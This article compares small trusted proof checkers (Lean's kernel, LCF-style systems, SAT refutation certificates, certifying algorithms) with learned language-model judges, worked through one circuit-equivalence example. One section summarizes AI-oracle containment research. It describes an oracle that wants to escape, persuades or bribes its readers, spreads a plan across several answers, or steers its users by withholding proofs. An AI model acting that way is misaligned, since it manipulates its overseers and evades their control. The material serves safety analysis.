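# Small Trusted Proof Checkers and Learned AI Judges of Human Work

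## Two ways for a machine to judge a person's work

Proof checkers and AI judges both examine a piece of work and accept or reject it. A proof checker is a program that compares each step of an argument with fixed rules. Mathematicians use proof checkers to confirm proofs, and chip designers use them to confirm that a circuit computes what it should. An AI judge is a trained model, today usually a language model, that takes in the work as text and produces a verdict as text. People use AI judges to mark mathematical solutions and review code. The two kinds of machine often agree, but the basis for their verdicts differs, and so does what a person may conclude from them.

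### One circuit, two verdicts

An engineer has a circuit with three inputs, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1. It computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c), so it outputs 1 when a and b are both 1 or when a and c are both 1. The engineer proposes replacing it with a AND (b OR c), which needs two gates instead of three, and claims that the two circuits give the same output for every input.

The proposal goes first to a formal checker, together with a table that the engineer's design software has written out, one row for each possible input:

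| a | b | c | a AND b | a AND c | old output | b OR c | new output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The checker confirms that all eight inputs are there, recomputes every entry and compares the two outputs row by row. The outputs match, so it accepts. The engineer then pastes the two formulas into a language model and asks whether they are equivalent. The model's answer, "equivalent", is also correct.

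The engineer's proposal is the *submission*, the human work being judged, and the machine's answer is the *verdict*. Suppose the engineer had mistakenly written a AND (b XOR c), where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. That circuit agrees with the old one on seven of the eight inputs and fails only when a, b and c are all 1. A verdict of "accept" on it would be a *false acceptance*, while a verdict of "reject" on the engineer's actual proposal, which is correct, would be a *false rejection*.

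A checker has *soundness* if it never accepts a false claim, and *completeness* if it accepts every correct submission. Either is easy to get alone, since a program can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. The table checker, if its code is right, is sound for circuits of any size. But it is complete only for small circuits, because each additional input wire doubles the table. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 128 input wires, so its table would have 2<sup>128</sup> rows, which is too many to write out, and the checker could never accept a correct proposal about it.

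Designers of formal checkers generally tolerate false rejections to avoid false acceptances. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) introduces CertiBlock, a system that does this explicitly. An untrusted optimizer proposes a change to a program, and a separate checker decides whether the change may ship. If anything goes wrong inside the checker, even a crash halfway through a test, the system rejects the change.

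The engineer's table is a *certificate*, a record from an untrusted program or person that a simple checker can use to confirm a claim. The software that wrote the table may be full of bugs, but the checker recomputes every entry, so a wrong entry would lead to a rejection and could not get a bad circuit accepted. CertiBlock follows the same principle. Its certificates give the kind of change, its location, and digital fingerprints of the program before and after. The checker recalculates the fingerprints before it reads anything else, and no field in the certificate can set the verdict. A certificate showing that a circuit is wrong can be much shorter than a table. The single row a = b = c = 1 is enough to refute the version with XOR.

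Programmers came to use certificates partly because of an embarrassing bug. In 1991 LEDA, a library of algorithms, gained a program that tests whether a graph, meaning a set of points joined by lines, can be drawn on a page with no two lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent its makers, Mehlhorn and Näher, a graph that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing that proved it wrong. They took some days to find the bug. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes the lesson they drew, which was that a program answering a complex question should not just give a yes or a no but justify its answer in a form the user can easily check. The program already produced a drawing when the answer was yes. When the answer was no, its makers had it point out one of two small patterns inside the graph that can't be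 drawn without crossings. The user only has to see that these patterns are impossible to draw. Only the program's writer needs the hard half of the underlying theorem, that every undrawable graph contains one of them.

The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for an acceptance to be right. For the engineer, it includes the checker's code, the compiler that translated it into machine instructions, the hardware, and the part that reads the circuit files. If that part loaded the new circuit twice by mistake, the checker would compare the circuit with itself and accept. Short programs are easier to get right, but they can still contain mistakes. Alkassar and colleagues admit that an earlier published checker for another graph problem, though short and simple, left out one of the tests it needed.

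Industrial-scale circuits show the same weak point. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) starts from tools whose certificates for multiplier circuits already passed existing checkers. Nothing tied those certificates to the circuit in the input file, so a translation error could have yielded a correct proof about a different circuit. Kaufmann and Saccomani closed the gap in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks proofs step by step), and certified 192 multipliers with 64-bit operands in under seven minutes each, without any giant table. They also list what must still be trusted: Lean's kernel, the small program that alone decides whether a proof passes; the Lean compiler, for one large calculation; and the wording of the final theorem. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the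 Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the kernel at about 8,000 lines of code, which is long but still possible for a person to read.

### What a trained model is

Nobody could draw up such a list for the other judge, a language model. A language model is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns a text, coded as numbers, into a prediction of the next word. The prediction depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. A large model has billions or even trillions of them, and no one knows how to choose good values in advance. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how developers find them. They start with random values and feed the model a passage of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct next word more likely. They repeat this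 trillions of times. Developers usually add further rounds of training in which the target is higher-scoring answers instead of the next word. A *learned judge* is a language model that someone asks, or specially trains, to score submissions or to accept and reject them.

Nobody writes down a rule about circuits during this process. The law that lets the engineer pull a out of the brackets is not stated on any line of the model that a reader could find and check. Researchers can read every parameter and record how each component responds to a given question, but these numbers do not explain the answer and are little help in predicting the next one. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the situation to growing a tomato plant, which one can water and weed around without knowing how it works. Researchers have worked out the procedures that models use for some simple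 tasks, and found that a model sometimes uses different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that look arbitrary. A right answer about a, b and c therefore does not guarantee a right answer about the same circuit with its wires renamed. If the model adds a paragraph of reasons to its "equivalent", those reasons come from the same source as the answer, and they become a certificate only when something else can check them.

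### Why people want a machine that only judges

Checking is often easier than finding, which is one reason to build a machine that judges the engineer's circuit rather than one that designs a better circuit itself. A person or a program may search for a long time before finding a smaller circuit, while the checker makes one pass through a certificate. Sarma and Hay (2017) observe in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that proofs, too, usually take far less computation to verify than to discover. The search doesn't have to be reliable, because however many bad ideas a person, a program or an AI tries, only one that passes the check is accepted.

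Computer scientists make the gap between finding an answer and checking it precise with the class NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is yes, some certificate lets a checker confirm it efficiently. The P versus NP problem is whether every such question can also be answered efficiently from scratch. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of how well language models produce and recognize facts, traces the gap between generating and verifying to this problem and calls generation "provably harder" for many problems. That claim is too strong for NP as a whole because P versus NP is still open, though most experts expect the gap to be real. For circuits, one row of their truth tables is always enough to show that two differ, whereas nobody knows a form of certificate that is always short when they agree. The multipliers are encouraging because they show that short enough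 certificates exist for some circuits engineers care about.

Whether a learned judge is better at checking work than at producing it has to be measured. There is some reason to expect that it is, because a verdict is a choice between a couple of words, while a full solution is a long sequence in which any step can go wrong. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, had three language models judge their own solutions step by step and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. Except on a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were right, making the two shares equal. The result therefore shows only that the models judged their own work better than they would have by approving every step.

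The other reason for wanting a machine that only judges comes from worries about very capable AI. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the *oracle*, an AI confined to answering questions. Such a system can affect the world only through the people who read its answers, but Armstrong and his co-authors thought it could still cause plenty of trouble. In a passage that Sarma and Hay quote, they warn that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world", and could work out which arguments or bribes would sway each person. The remedies that Sarma and Hay list include running the oracle in a simulated world, resetting it after every question, and restricting its output to "yes" or "no".

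Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed the last of these into a specific design, the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape its confinement, and that at least one possible answer would eventually get it released. The designers therefore draw up a list of permitted answers and leave out any that might have this effect. If they cannot judge answers one by one, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the oracle gets one question and may answer only "yes" or "no", which is unlikely to persuade anyone to do anything.

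The design requires that the AI's reward depend only on the current answer. Otherwise, the AI could spread a plan over many harmless-looking replies. Splitting a question between two oracles brings back the same danger. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust messages of up to five bits but need one of 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. Asking one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest can produce a combination that nobody vetted, unless the designers can settle the first oracle's reward before they run the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against questions where the answer can make itself true, such as which share price will rise. The engineer's question avoids this problem because no reply can change whether two circuits agree.

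Restricting the output in this way limits what an AI can do to its users, but it doesn't make the answer correct, because a false "equivalent" fits in one bit as easily as a true one. It also conflicts with the lesson of the graph program, whose makers concluded that users should not have to accept a bare yes or no. The output can be limited and the justification still checked if the justification goes to a program and only the verdict goes to the person. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about getting useful work out of an AI with the wrong goals, describes such an arrangement. People choose a theorem, the AI writes a proof, and a theorem checker reads the proof, outputs a single bit and deletes the proof. If the checker is sound, the AI cannot make a false theorem pass. But it can still steer its users towards other questions by withholding a proof it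 could have given, which the post describes as a possibly fatal problem.

That problem is smaller when a person did the work. The engineer supplies both the question and the evidence, and a formal checker can reach its verdict without AI. But when a language model answers "equivalent", that one-bit answer is the model's own output, and no proof has constrained it.

With either judge, the engineer still has to check that the question is the right one. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes this division of work, in which the verifier checks the answer and the human checks the question. Here the engineer asked both judges whether the outputs match for every input. The engineer may also need the new circuit to respond within a certain time, but asked neither judge about that. Both judges accepted on the question they were asked. The proof checker's acceptance comes with a table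 that anyone can recompute, and the checker is short enough to read. The learned judge gives only its verdict, though someone could measure its record on similar questions.

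## How a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof

The engineer's table works because three wires have only eight settings. A claim about every whole number, or about any two propositions, has no such table, so its proof has to be an argument that a checker follows step by step. The arguments people write leave out too much for a small program to follow, so a proof assistant first translates them into a far more explicit language and then passes the result to its kernel. The translated argument serves as a certificate, as the engineer's table did.

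### From source text to proof term

Take the claim that if P and Q are both true, then so are Q and P. Freer and Subramanian use it as an example, and a Lean user could prove it like this:

```
theorem and_swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the formal statement. It introduces two propositions, P and Q, gives the name h to the assumption that both hold (∧ means "and"), and ends with the claim, Q ∧ P. The indented lines are *tactics*, commands that build the proof. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal Q ∧ P into two smaller goals, Q and P. The next two lines prove Q from the right half of h and P from the left half.

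The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes what Lean does with this text. A parser turns the characters into a tree that shows how the symbols group together, and macros expand shorthand into more basic syntax. *Elaboration* then translates the result into Lean's core language and fills in whatever the user left out. Lean runs the tactics during this stage. The kernel checks the output. Lean goes through these stages one command at a time, because a command may define new notation for later commands.

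The output of elaboration is a *proof term*, and it looks like a small program. In programming, a type is a label for the kind of value an expression has: 3 is a natural number, and a function that doubles numbers has the type "natural number → natural number". Lean treats propositions as types too. A proof of P is a value of type P, and a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Checking a proof then amounts to checking that an expression has the type its author claims, which compilers do for ordinary programs all the time. With every detail written out, the term for the example is:

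```
fun (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) =>
  And.intro Q P (And.right P Q h) (And.left P Q h)
```

This term is a function that takes P, Q and a proof h of P ∧ Q, and pairs the right half of h with the left half, in that order. Freer and Subramanian write the proof in three styles, one without tactics, and all three produce this term.

The elaborator has more to do for larger proofs. For instance, the core language has no recursive definitions, so the elaborator has to rewrite a function that calls itself using a few basic forms of recursion that always terminate. Tactics may also run long searches. In slides from 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, asks a tactic to prove that the list 1, 2, 3 equals its reverse. The tactic simplifies the goal to "False" and gets stuck, so no proof term reaches the kernel. Most false claims fail at this stage. The kernel is needed when a bug in a tactic lets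 it produce a "proof" of a false claim.

### The example, rule by rule

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, sets out the kernel's rules as short pieces of pseudocode. The example needs four of them:

- **Variable.** A variable has the type it received when it was introduced.
- **Constant.** For a name such as `And.intro`, the kernel looks up the type in its list of declarations that have already passed.
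- **Application.** To apply f to x, f must be a function, and the type of x must match the type f expects. The result has f's output type.
- **Function.** For a function that takes h of type A, the kernel checks that A is a type and works out the type B of the function's body for an arbitrary h. The function then has type A → B.

The term uses three constants. For any propositions A and B, `And.intro` turns a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of A ∧ B, while `And.left` and `And.right` turn a proof of A ∧ B into a proof of A and of B respectively. The kernel works from the inside out:

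| Part of the term | Rule | Type |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | variable | P ∧ Q |
| `And.right P Q` | constant, then application | P ∧ Q → Q |
| `And.right P Q h` | application | Q |
| `And.left P Q h` | constant, then application | P |
| `And.intro Q P` | constant, then application | Q → P → Q ∧ P |
| `And.intro Q P (And.right P Q h) (And.left P Q h)` | application, twice | Q ∧ P |
| the whole term | function, three times | for all P and Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |

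The kernel has now computed which statement the term proves. It compares this statement with the one the user claimed to prove and, because they match, adds the theorem to its list.

Suppose a faulty tactic puts the two halves in the wrong order and produces `And.intro Q P (And.left P Q h) (And.right P Q h)`. The function `And.intro Q P` takes a proof of Q as its next argument, but `And.left P Q h` is a proof of P. The kernel compares P with Q and stops with an error because they are different variables. A different bug might produce `And.intro P Q (And.left P Q h) (And.right P Q h)`. Every argument in this term has the right type, and the term is a valid proof that P ∧ Q implies P ∧ Q. The kernel rejects it only at the last step, when it compares that statement with the user's claim.

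Comparing types can require calculation. Lean treats two expressions as equal if unfolding their definitions and computing gives the same result, so it can check 2 + 2 = 4 by arithmetic alone. Lean can check the engineer's claim about circuits the same way. A user states that the two formulas agree for all a, b and c, and a tactic splits the claim into eight goals, one for each row of the table. For each goal, the kernel computes both sides and gets the same value. With XOR in place of OR, this works for seven goals, but the eighth requires a proof that true equals false.

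The kernel also has to check definitions, because some lead to contradictions. For example, suppose each member of a type called Bad contains a proof that Bad has no members. Any member would contradict its own existence, so Bad has no members. But a proof that Bad has no members is all one needs to build a member, and from this contradiction Lean could prove anything. The kernel blocks such definitions with a rule about where a new type may appear in its own description. Code that only searches for proofs can ignore the rule. Aesop, a proof-search tool for Lean, uses a type that the rule forbids, which Lean allows under the label "unsafe" and keeps out of proofs. The kernel can still check every proof that Aesop finds.

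*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), which describes an independent checker of the same name, states the core of Lean's logic in only thirteen rules for typing and equality. One of these is a placeholder for the extra equations that come with each new data type. A real kernel is much longer than its rules because it also has to be fast.

### Keeping the proof or protecting the theorem

Lean can write a proof term to a file after checking it, so somebody who distrusts Lean can check the proof again with their own program. A proof assistant that allows this satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson, quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's definition, which requires "independent checking by a small program". The program can be small even if the proof fills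 several megabytes, because it only has to check that each step follows one of the rules.

For Lean, an exporter writes out the theorem, its proof and everything they depend on. An independent checker checks this file and prints the theorem so the user can confirm it is the right one. Nobody has to trust the exporter, because if it garbles the proof, the checker rejects it, and if it garbles the theorem, the printout differs from what the user expects. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the checker's author, and the compiler or interpreter for the language the checker is written in. Most checkers also rely on a third-party library for arithmetic with large numbers. Running several checkers reduces the risk, since a false theorem gets through only if all of them accept it. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration in algebra, rechecked its results with the checker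 Lean4Lean for this reason.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs Lean proof checkers on the same tests, had 36 entries in late November 2026. The entries are written in languages ranging from Rust and Haskell to COBOL and assembly code, and some are variants of one another. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. Nine other entries accepted at least one invalid proof, so an independent checker can still be wrong. Rechecking even a large library takes little processor time. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, had more than 266,000 theorems in March 2026, and the official kernel checks it in about 34 minutes of processor time, compared with about one minute for the fastest entry.

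In 1972, Robin Milner built a proof assistant called LCF ("Logic for Computable Functions") at Stanford. Its computer could address little more than a megabyte, and large proofs filled the memory. In the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner had the program carry out each step of a proof and then discard it, keeping only the theorem. To ensure that every stored "theorem" really came from a proof, he gave theorems a protected data type, a design now known as the *LCF architecture*. Only a few functions, the logic's axioms and inference rules, can create a value of this type. Other code can store theorems and pass them to the rules, but the programming language, ML, rejects code that tries to create one in any other way.

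In such a system, the proof that P ∧ Q implies Q ∧ P is a sequence of function calls. The sign ⊢ separates the assumptions of a theorem from its conclusion:

1. The assumption rule takes the formula P ∧ Q and returns the theorem P ∧ Q ⊢ P ∧ Q.
2. The rule for the right half turns this into P ∧ Q ⊢ Q.
3. The rule for the left half turns it into P ∧ Q ⊢ P.
4. The pairing rule combines the two into P ∧ Q ⊢ Q ∧ P.
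5. The implication rule moves the assumption across and returns ⊢ P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P.

These are the same steps as in the Lean term, but they are carried out instead of written down. If a tactic passes the halves to the pairing rule in the wrong order, it gets P ∧ Q ⊢ P ∧ Q, which is true but not the intended theorem. Other mistakes, such as asking for the right half of a formula that has no "and" in it, make the rule fail. The rules never produce a false theorem, so a later check would have nothing to reject.

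HOL Light and Isabelle both use this architecture. Its trusted base contains both the code for the inference rules and the ML system, which must prevent other code from making theorems. Paulson concedes that a sceptic has to trust this kernel, because it leaves no record to check elsewhere. The choice of language matters a good deal. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a 2026 teaching text, builds a small checker in Python, where a programmer can define a new kind of object that passes every equality test. An attacker could use such an object to make any conclusion match any claim, so the checker accepts only the exact kinds of object that it defines itself.

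The two designs can be combined, and Isabelle can also produce proofs for a separate small checker. Lean lets users run their own code inside the proof assistant, and code written to get around the kernel can add a theorem to the list of accepted theorems unchecked. A tool called lean4checker guards against this by running the stored proofs through the kernel again. Paulson wants proofs that people can read as a further safeguard. A readable proof can directly convince a mathematician who distrusts computers, which a second program will not do. It also sometimes exposes a wrong definition, because the steps don't go as expected.

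### How large real kernels are

HOL Light has one of the smallest kernels in serious use. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, put its kernel at about 400 lines of OCaml in 2006. The Python checker in the teaching text has 234 lines, but its logic is far simpler. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's C++ kernel at 8,000 lines in March 2026, about twenty times the length of HOL Light's. Rocq's kernel is longer still, with tens of thousands of lines of OCaml.

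These figures depend on which code is counted. In *Trusted codebase size*, a thread on Lean's forum, Martin Dvořák (2025) asked how many lines of code a user has to trust. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who works on Lean, guessed about 20,000 for the official kernel and explained that the code doesn't mark exactly where the kernel ends. Van Doorn put two independent checkers, Lean4Lean and the Rust program nanoda, at 6,000 to 8,000 lines, including code that only prints results.

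Kernels differ in size partly because their logics differ. HOL Light uses higher-order logic, whose simple types the kernel can compare without running a computation. The Lean and Rocq kernels must be able to run computations to compare types, and they also need rules for data types. Most of the remaining difference comes from features added for speed. According to Carneiro, Lean's designers wanted a leaner kernel than Rocq's, but Lean 4 added built-in arithmetic for large numbers and other performance features, which introduced some bugs that let false proofs through.

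### What an acceptance guarantees

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good model of how to state such a guarantee. seL4 is the core of an operating system, and its developers used Isabelle to prove that its C code does what its specification requires. The document lists what they took for granted: the hardware works as specified, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) and some 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, and no other device overwrites the system's memory. A person who wants to trust seL4 can therefore examine a few small, specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code.

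At the end come two assumptions that the developers set apart because they concern the proof itself: that the axioms of higher-order logic are consistent, and that the prover checked this particular proof correctly. Every machine-checked proof rests on something like these. Spelled out a little further, the guarantee is that the formal statement holds, provided that:

1. the logic is consistent, meaning that it cannot prove both a claim and its opposite;
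2. the kernel implements this logic and accepts only what the rules allow;
3. the compiler, the operating system and the hardware run the kernel correctly; and
4. any axioms that the proof adds to the logic are acceptable.

Whether the formal statement is what the person meant is a separate matter, which no kernel can settle.

Few mathematicians worry that Lean's logic is inconsistent. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) describes it as only slightly stronger than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Carneiro proved earlier that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory remains consistent with added axioms for certain very large infinite sets. That proof was about Lean 3 and doesn't apply directly to Lean 4, which changed the logic, though later work covers some of the changes.

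A consistent logic is enough to trust a proof that the engineer's two circuits always agree. If they differed on some input, Lean could compute both outputs and prove that they differ, which would contradict the first proof. But a consistent logic could in principle prove that a program eventually stops when it actually runs forever, because no finite computation would expose the mistake. To rule that out, one has to believe that what the axioms imply about computations is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency.

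**Running the kernel.** The third premise can fail because of anything from a compiler bug to a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. Repeating the check on another machine, with a checker written in another language, guards against most of these failures. For some processors, seL4's developers also no longer have to trust the compiler, because automatic tools prove that the compiled code matches the C code. When a calculation is too slow for the kernel, Lean users sometimes have Lean compile it and trust the result. Freer and Subramanian say this can be up to 10,000 times faster, but it adds the whole compiler to the trusted base, and independent checkers cannot recheck the result. Kaufmann and Saccomani used this method for their multipliers, so their list of what must be trusted includes the compiler.

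The kernel does not check whether an axiom is true. It accepts any axiom that is properly formed, including one that 1 equals 2. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets a user leave a gap in a proof, and it treats the gap as an axiom. Users should therefore have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. Normally the list contains at most three standard axioms, and any others need an explanation. One standard axiom makes propositions equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when they build the integers from pairs of natural numbers. The third, the axiom of choice, picks a member from any type that has one.

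How far to go with such checks depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For an honest proof, the tick marks in the editor and the list of axioms are usually enough. For a malicious one, it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where hostile code can do no damage. Comparator then takes the proof term out of the sandbox, runs it through the kernel, and checks that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file. The user still relies on Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator's own code, the sandbox, and the person who wrote the theorem.

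seL4's developers have a view on which assumptions deserve the most worry. They consider an error by the prover very unlikely, and think the items about hardware and low-level code "much more likely to cause problems". That seems right for a finished proof by careful people. It is less reassuring when the author of the proof is looking for a hole in the checker.

### Proving the checker correct

People can gain confidence that a kernel implements its logic by reading the code, or by having a proof assistant check a proof that it does. With the proof, a person still has to read the rules of the logic and the theorem that connects them to the code, but this is much less work than reading thousands of lines of optimized C++.

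Carneiro is attempting this for Lean. Lean4Lean is a checker written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so Carneiro can also use Lean to state and check theorems about the checker. Lean4Lean closely follows the C++ kernel and can check all of Mathlib, though it takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the kernel by Carneiro's measurements. Carneiro aims to prove, roughly, that whenever the program assigns a type to an expression, the rules of the logic assign it that type too.

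The proof is not finished. Carneiro has verified parts of the program, but has not yet specified exactly which equations a valid data type may add to the logic. Some basic facts also remain unproved, such as that any two types of the same expression are equal. Carneiro once had a proof of this, but one of its lemmas turned out to be wrong. The consistency of Lean's logic doesn't depend on it. The project has uncovered a bug in the official kernel that let false proofs through, and Lean's developers fixed it. In the Lean Kernel Arena, Lean4Lean rejects all 97 invalid proofs, but also rejects seven of the 150 valid ones.

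MetaRocq is a similar project for Rocq and includes a verified kernel. Work on it also revealed a bug in Rocq. Both projects still leave a compiler in the trusted base. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, explains how CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of ML, avoids this. Its developers wrote a tiny compiler in pure logic, proved it correct, and used it to build a larger one. The result was a compiler in machine code and a proof that this code matches the source. Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, is a version of HOL Light built on CakeML. Its correctness theorem, checked in another proof assistant called HOL4, applies to the machine code, so it covers both the kernel and the compiler. Users must still trust HOL4 and the hardware.

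The consistency of the kernel's logic also remains to be established, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits how this can be done. A consistent system with enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs cannot prove its own consistency. The proof uses a sentence G that amounts to "this system has no proof of G". If the system is consistent, it has no proof of G, so G is true. This reasoning can be carried out within the system, so the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove "this system is consistent", it could prove G, which is impossible in a consistent system.

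It may therefore be possible to prove in Lean that its kernel follows the rules, but not that the rules never lead to a contradiction. For many logics of this kind, a proof that type checking always terminates would imply that the logic is consistent, so the system cannot prove this about itself. MetaRocq assumes that type checking terminates. Carneiro faces a further obstacle because Lean's type checking can run forever on certain contrived inputs. Lean4Lean stops after 1,000 nested calls, which at worst makes it reject a valid proof.

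A stronger system can prove a weaker one consistent. In 2006 Harrison used HOL Light to prove the consistency of its own logic without the axiom that infinite sets exist, and then, after adding a new axiom, the consistency of the full logic. But anyone who doubts the full logic has more reason to doubt it with an extra axiom. Even if Gödel's theorem allowed a system to prove its own consistency, the proof would be weak evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. The evidence people do have is that mathematicians have worked with these axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction.

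## Type checkers, certificates and circuit equivalence

A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof without relying on whatever found it, and the same arrangement works outside mathematics. Chip designers often check whether two circuits are equivalent with a SAT (satisfiability) solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. A modern solver has tens of thousands of lines of heavily optimized code, and its developers keep changing it. But nobody has to trust the solver if it also writes a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

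### The two circuits as one question

To check the engineer's claim with a solver, one feeds the same a, b and c to both circuits and joins their outputs with an XOR gate. Engineers call the combined circuit a *miter*. Its output is 1 exactly when the two circuits disagree, so the circuits are equivalent if no input produces a 1.

SAT solvers read formulas as lists of *clauses*. A clause joins a few conditions with "or", and all the clauses must hold at once. The translation gives each internal wire a letter and describes each AND or OR gate with three clauses, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The old circuit's output is o and the new one's is n:

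| Part of the miter | Clauses |
|---|---|
| d = a AND b | (1) ¬d ∨ a, (2) ¬d ∨ b, (3) d ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b |
| e = a AND c | (4) ¬e ∨ a, (5) ¬e ∨ c, (6) e ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬c |
| o = d OR e | (7) ¬d ∨ o, (8) ¬e ∨ o, (9) ¬o ∨ d ∨ e |
| f = b OR c | (10) ¬b ∨ f, (11) ¬c ∨ f, (12) ¬f ∨ b ∨ c |
| n = a AND f | (13) ¬n ∨ a, (14) ¬n ∨ f, (15) n ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬f |
| o XOR n is 1 | (16) o ∨ n, (17) ¬o ∨ ¬n |

Clause 1, for instance, rules out d being 1 while a is 0. If some input made the outputs differ, the values on the eight wires would satisfy all 17 clauses. Showing that no values satisfy them all therefore proves that the outputs always match.

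One rule, *resolution*, can show this. Given a clause that contains x and another that contains ¬x, it cancels x and joins what is left of both. The new clause must hold because x is either 0 or 1, and in either case one of the two clauses has to rely on its other conditions. In the following refutation, each row starts with the first clause listed and resolves it with the others in turn:

| New clause | Resolve in this order | In words |
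|---|---|---|
| (18) ¬o ∨ a | 9, 1, 4 | If the old output is 1, so is a. |
| (19) ¬o ∨ f | 9, 2, 10, 5, 11 | If the old output is 1, so is b or c. |
| (20) n | 15, 18, 19, 16 | The new output is 1. |
| (21) o ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬f | 12, 3, 7, 6, 8 | If a is 1 and so is b or c, the old output is 1. |
| (22) empty | 21, 13, 14, 17, 20 | Contradiction. |

In the first row, resolving clause 9 with clause 1 cancels d and leaves ¬o ∨ a ∨ e, and clause 4 then cancels e. Clause 20 follows because at least one output must be 1, and if the old output is 1, clauses 18 and 19 make the new one 1 as well. But a new output of 1 requires a and f to be 1, which makes the old output 1 too, and clause 17 rules out both outputs being 1. The last row therefore ends in the empty clause, which has no conditions left and so cannot be satisfied. The refutation takes 17 resolution steps, and a program needs no information about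 circuits to check them.

The truth table is shorter for three inputs, but for 128, a machine checking a billion billion rows per second would need about ten trillion years. The list of clauses grows with the number of gates instead. One proof step can also cover an enormous number of input combinations, as clause 18 does for every combination that makes the old output 1. The refutation can still be long. Multipliers are known to be hard for this method, and Kaufmann and Saccomani used algebraic certificates alongside SAT proofs for theirs.

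Now suppose the engineer had proposed a OR (b AND c). The miter for this circuit has clauses that some values do satisfy, and the solver can return a = 1, b = 0, c = 0. The old circuit gives 0 for this input and the proposed one gives 1. Anyone can confirm that by working out both outputs, so the solver's "satisfiable" needs no further proof. (The circuits also disagree when a is 0 and b and c are both 1.)

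### Certifying algorithms

SAT solving fits a general pattern that Mehlhorn and Näher, the makers of LEDA, described with Ross McConnell and Pascal Schweitzer in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). For an input x, a certifying program returns an answer y and a certificate w, which they call a witness, and a separate checker tests a condition W(x, y, w). Whenever the condition holds, y must be a correct answer for x. A simple program must be able to test the condition, preferably in no more time than the original program took. The proof that the condition guarantees a correct answer should also be easy to understand, because the user's confidence depends on it.

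A program that computes the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 can return 12 along with the witness 12 = 3 × 84 − 4 × 60. The checker checks that the equation holds and that 12 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 12 and cannot be larger.

McConnell and his co-authors also show that, in principle, every deterministic program with a formal correctness proof has a certifying version. The witness can consist of the program, its correctness proof and a record of the run. This helps little in practice because the checker then has to check the proof. Programs that use random numbers and have a small chance of error are harder to certify, since a record of the run does not show whether its answer was wrong.

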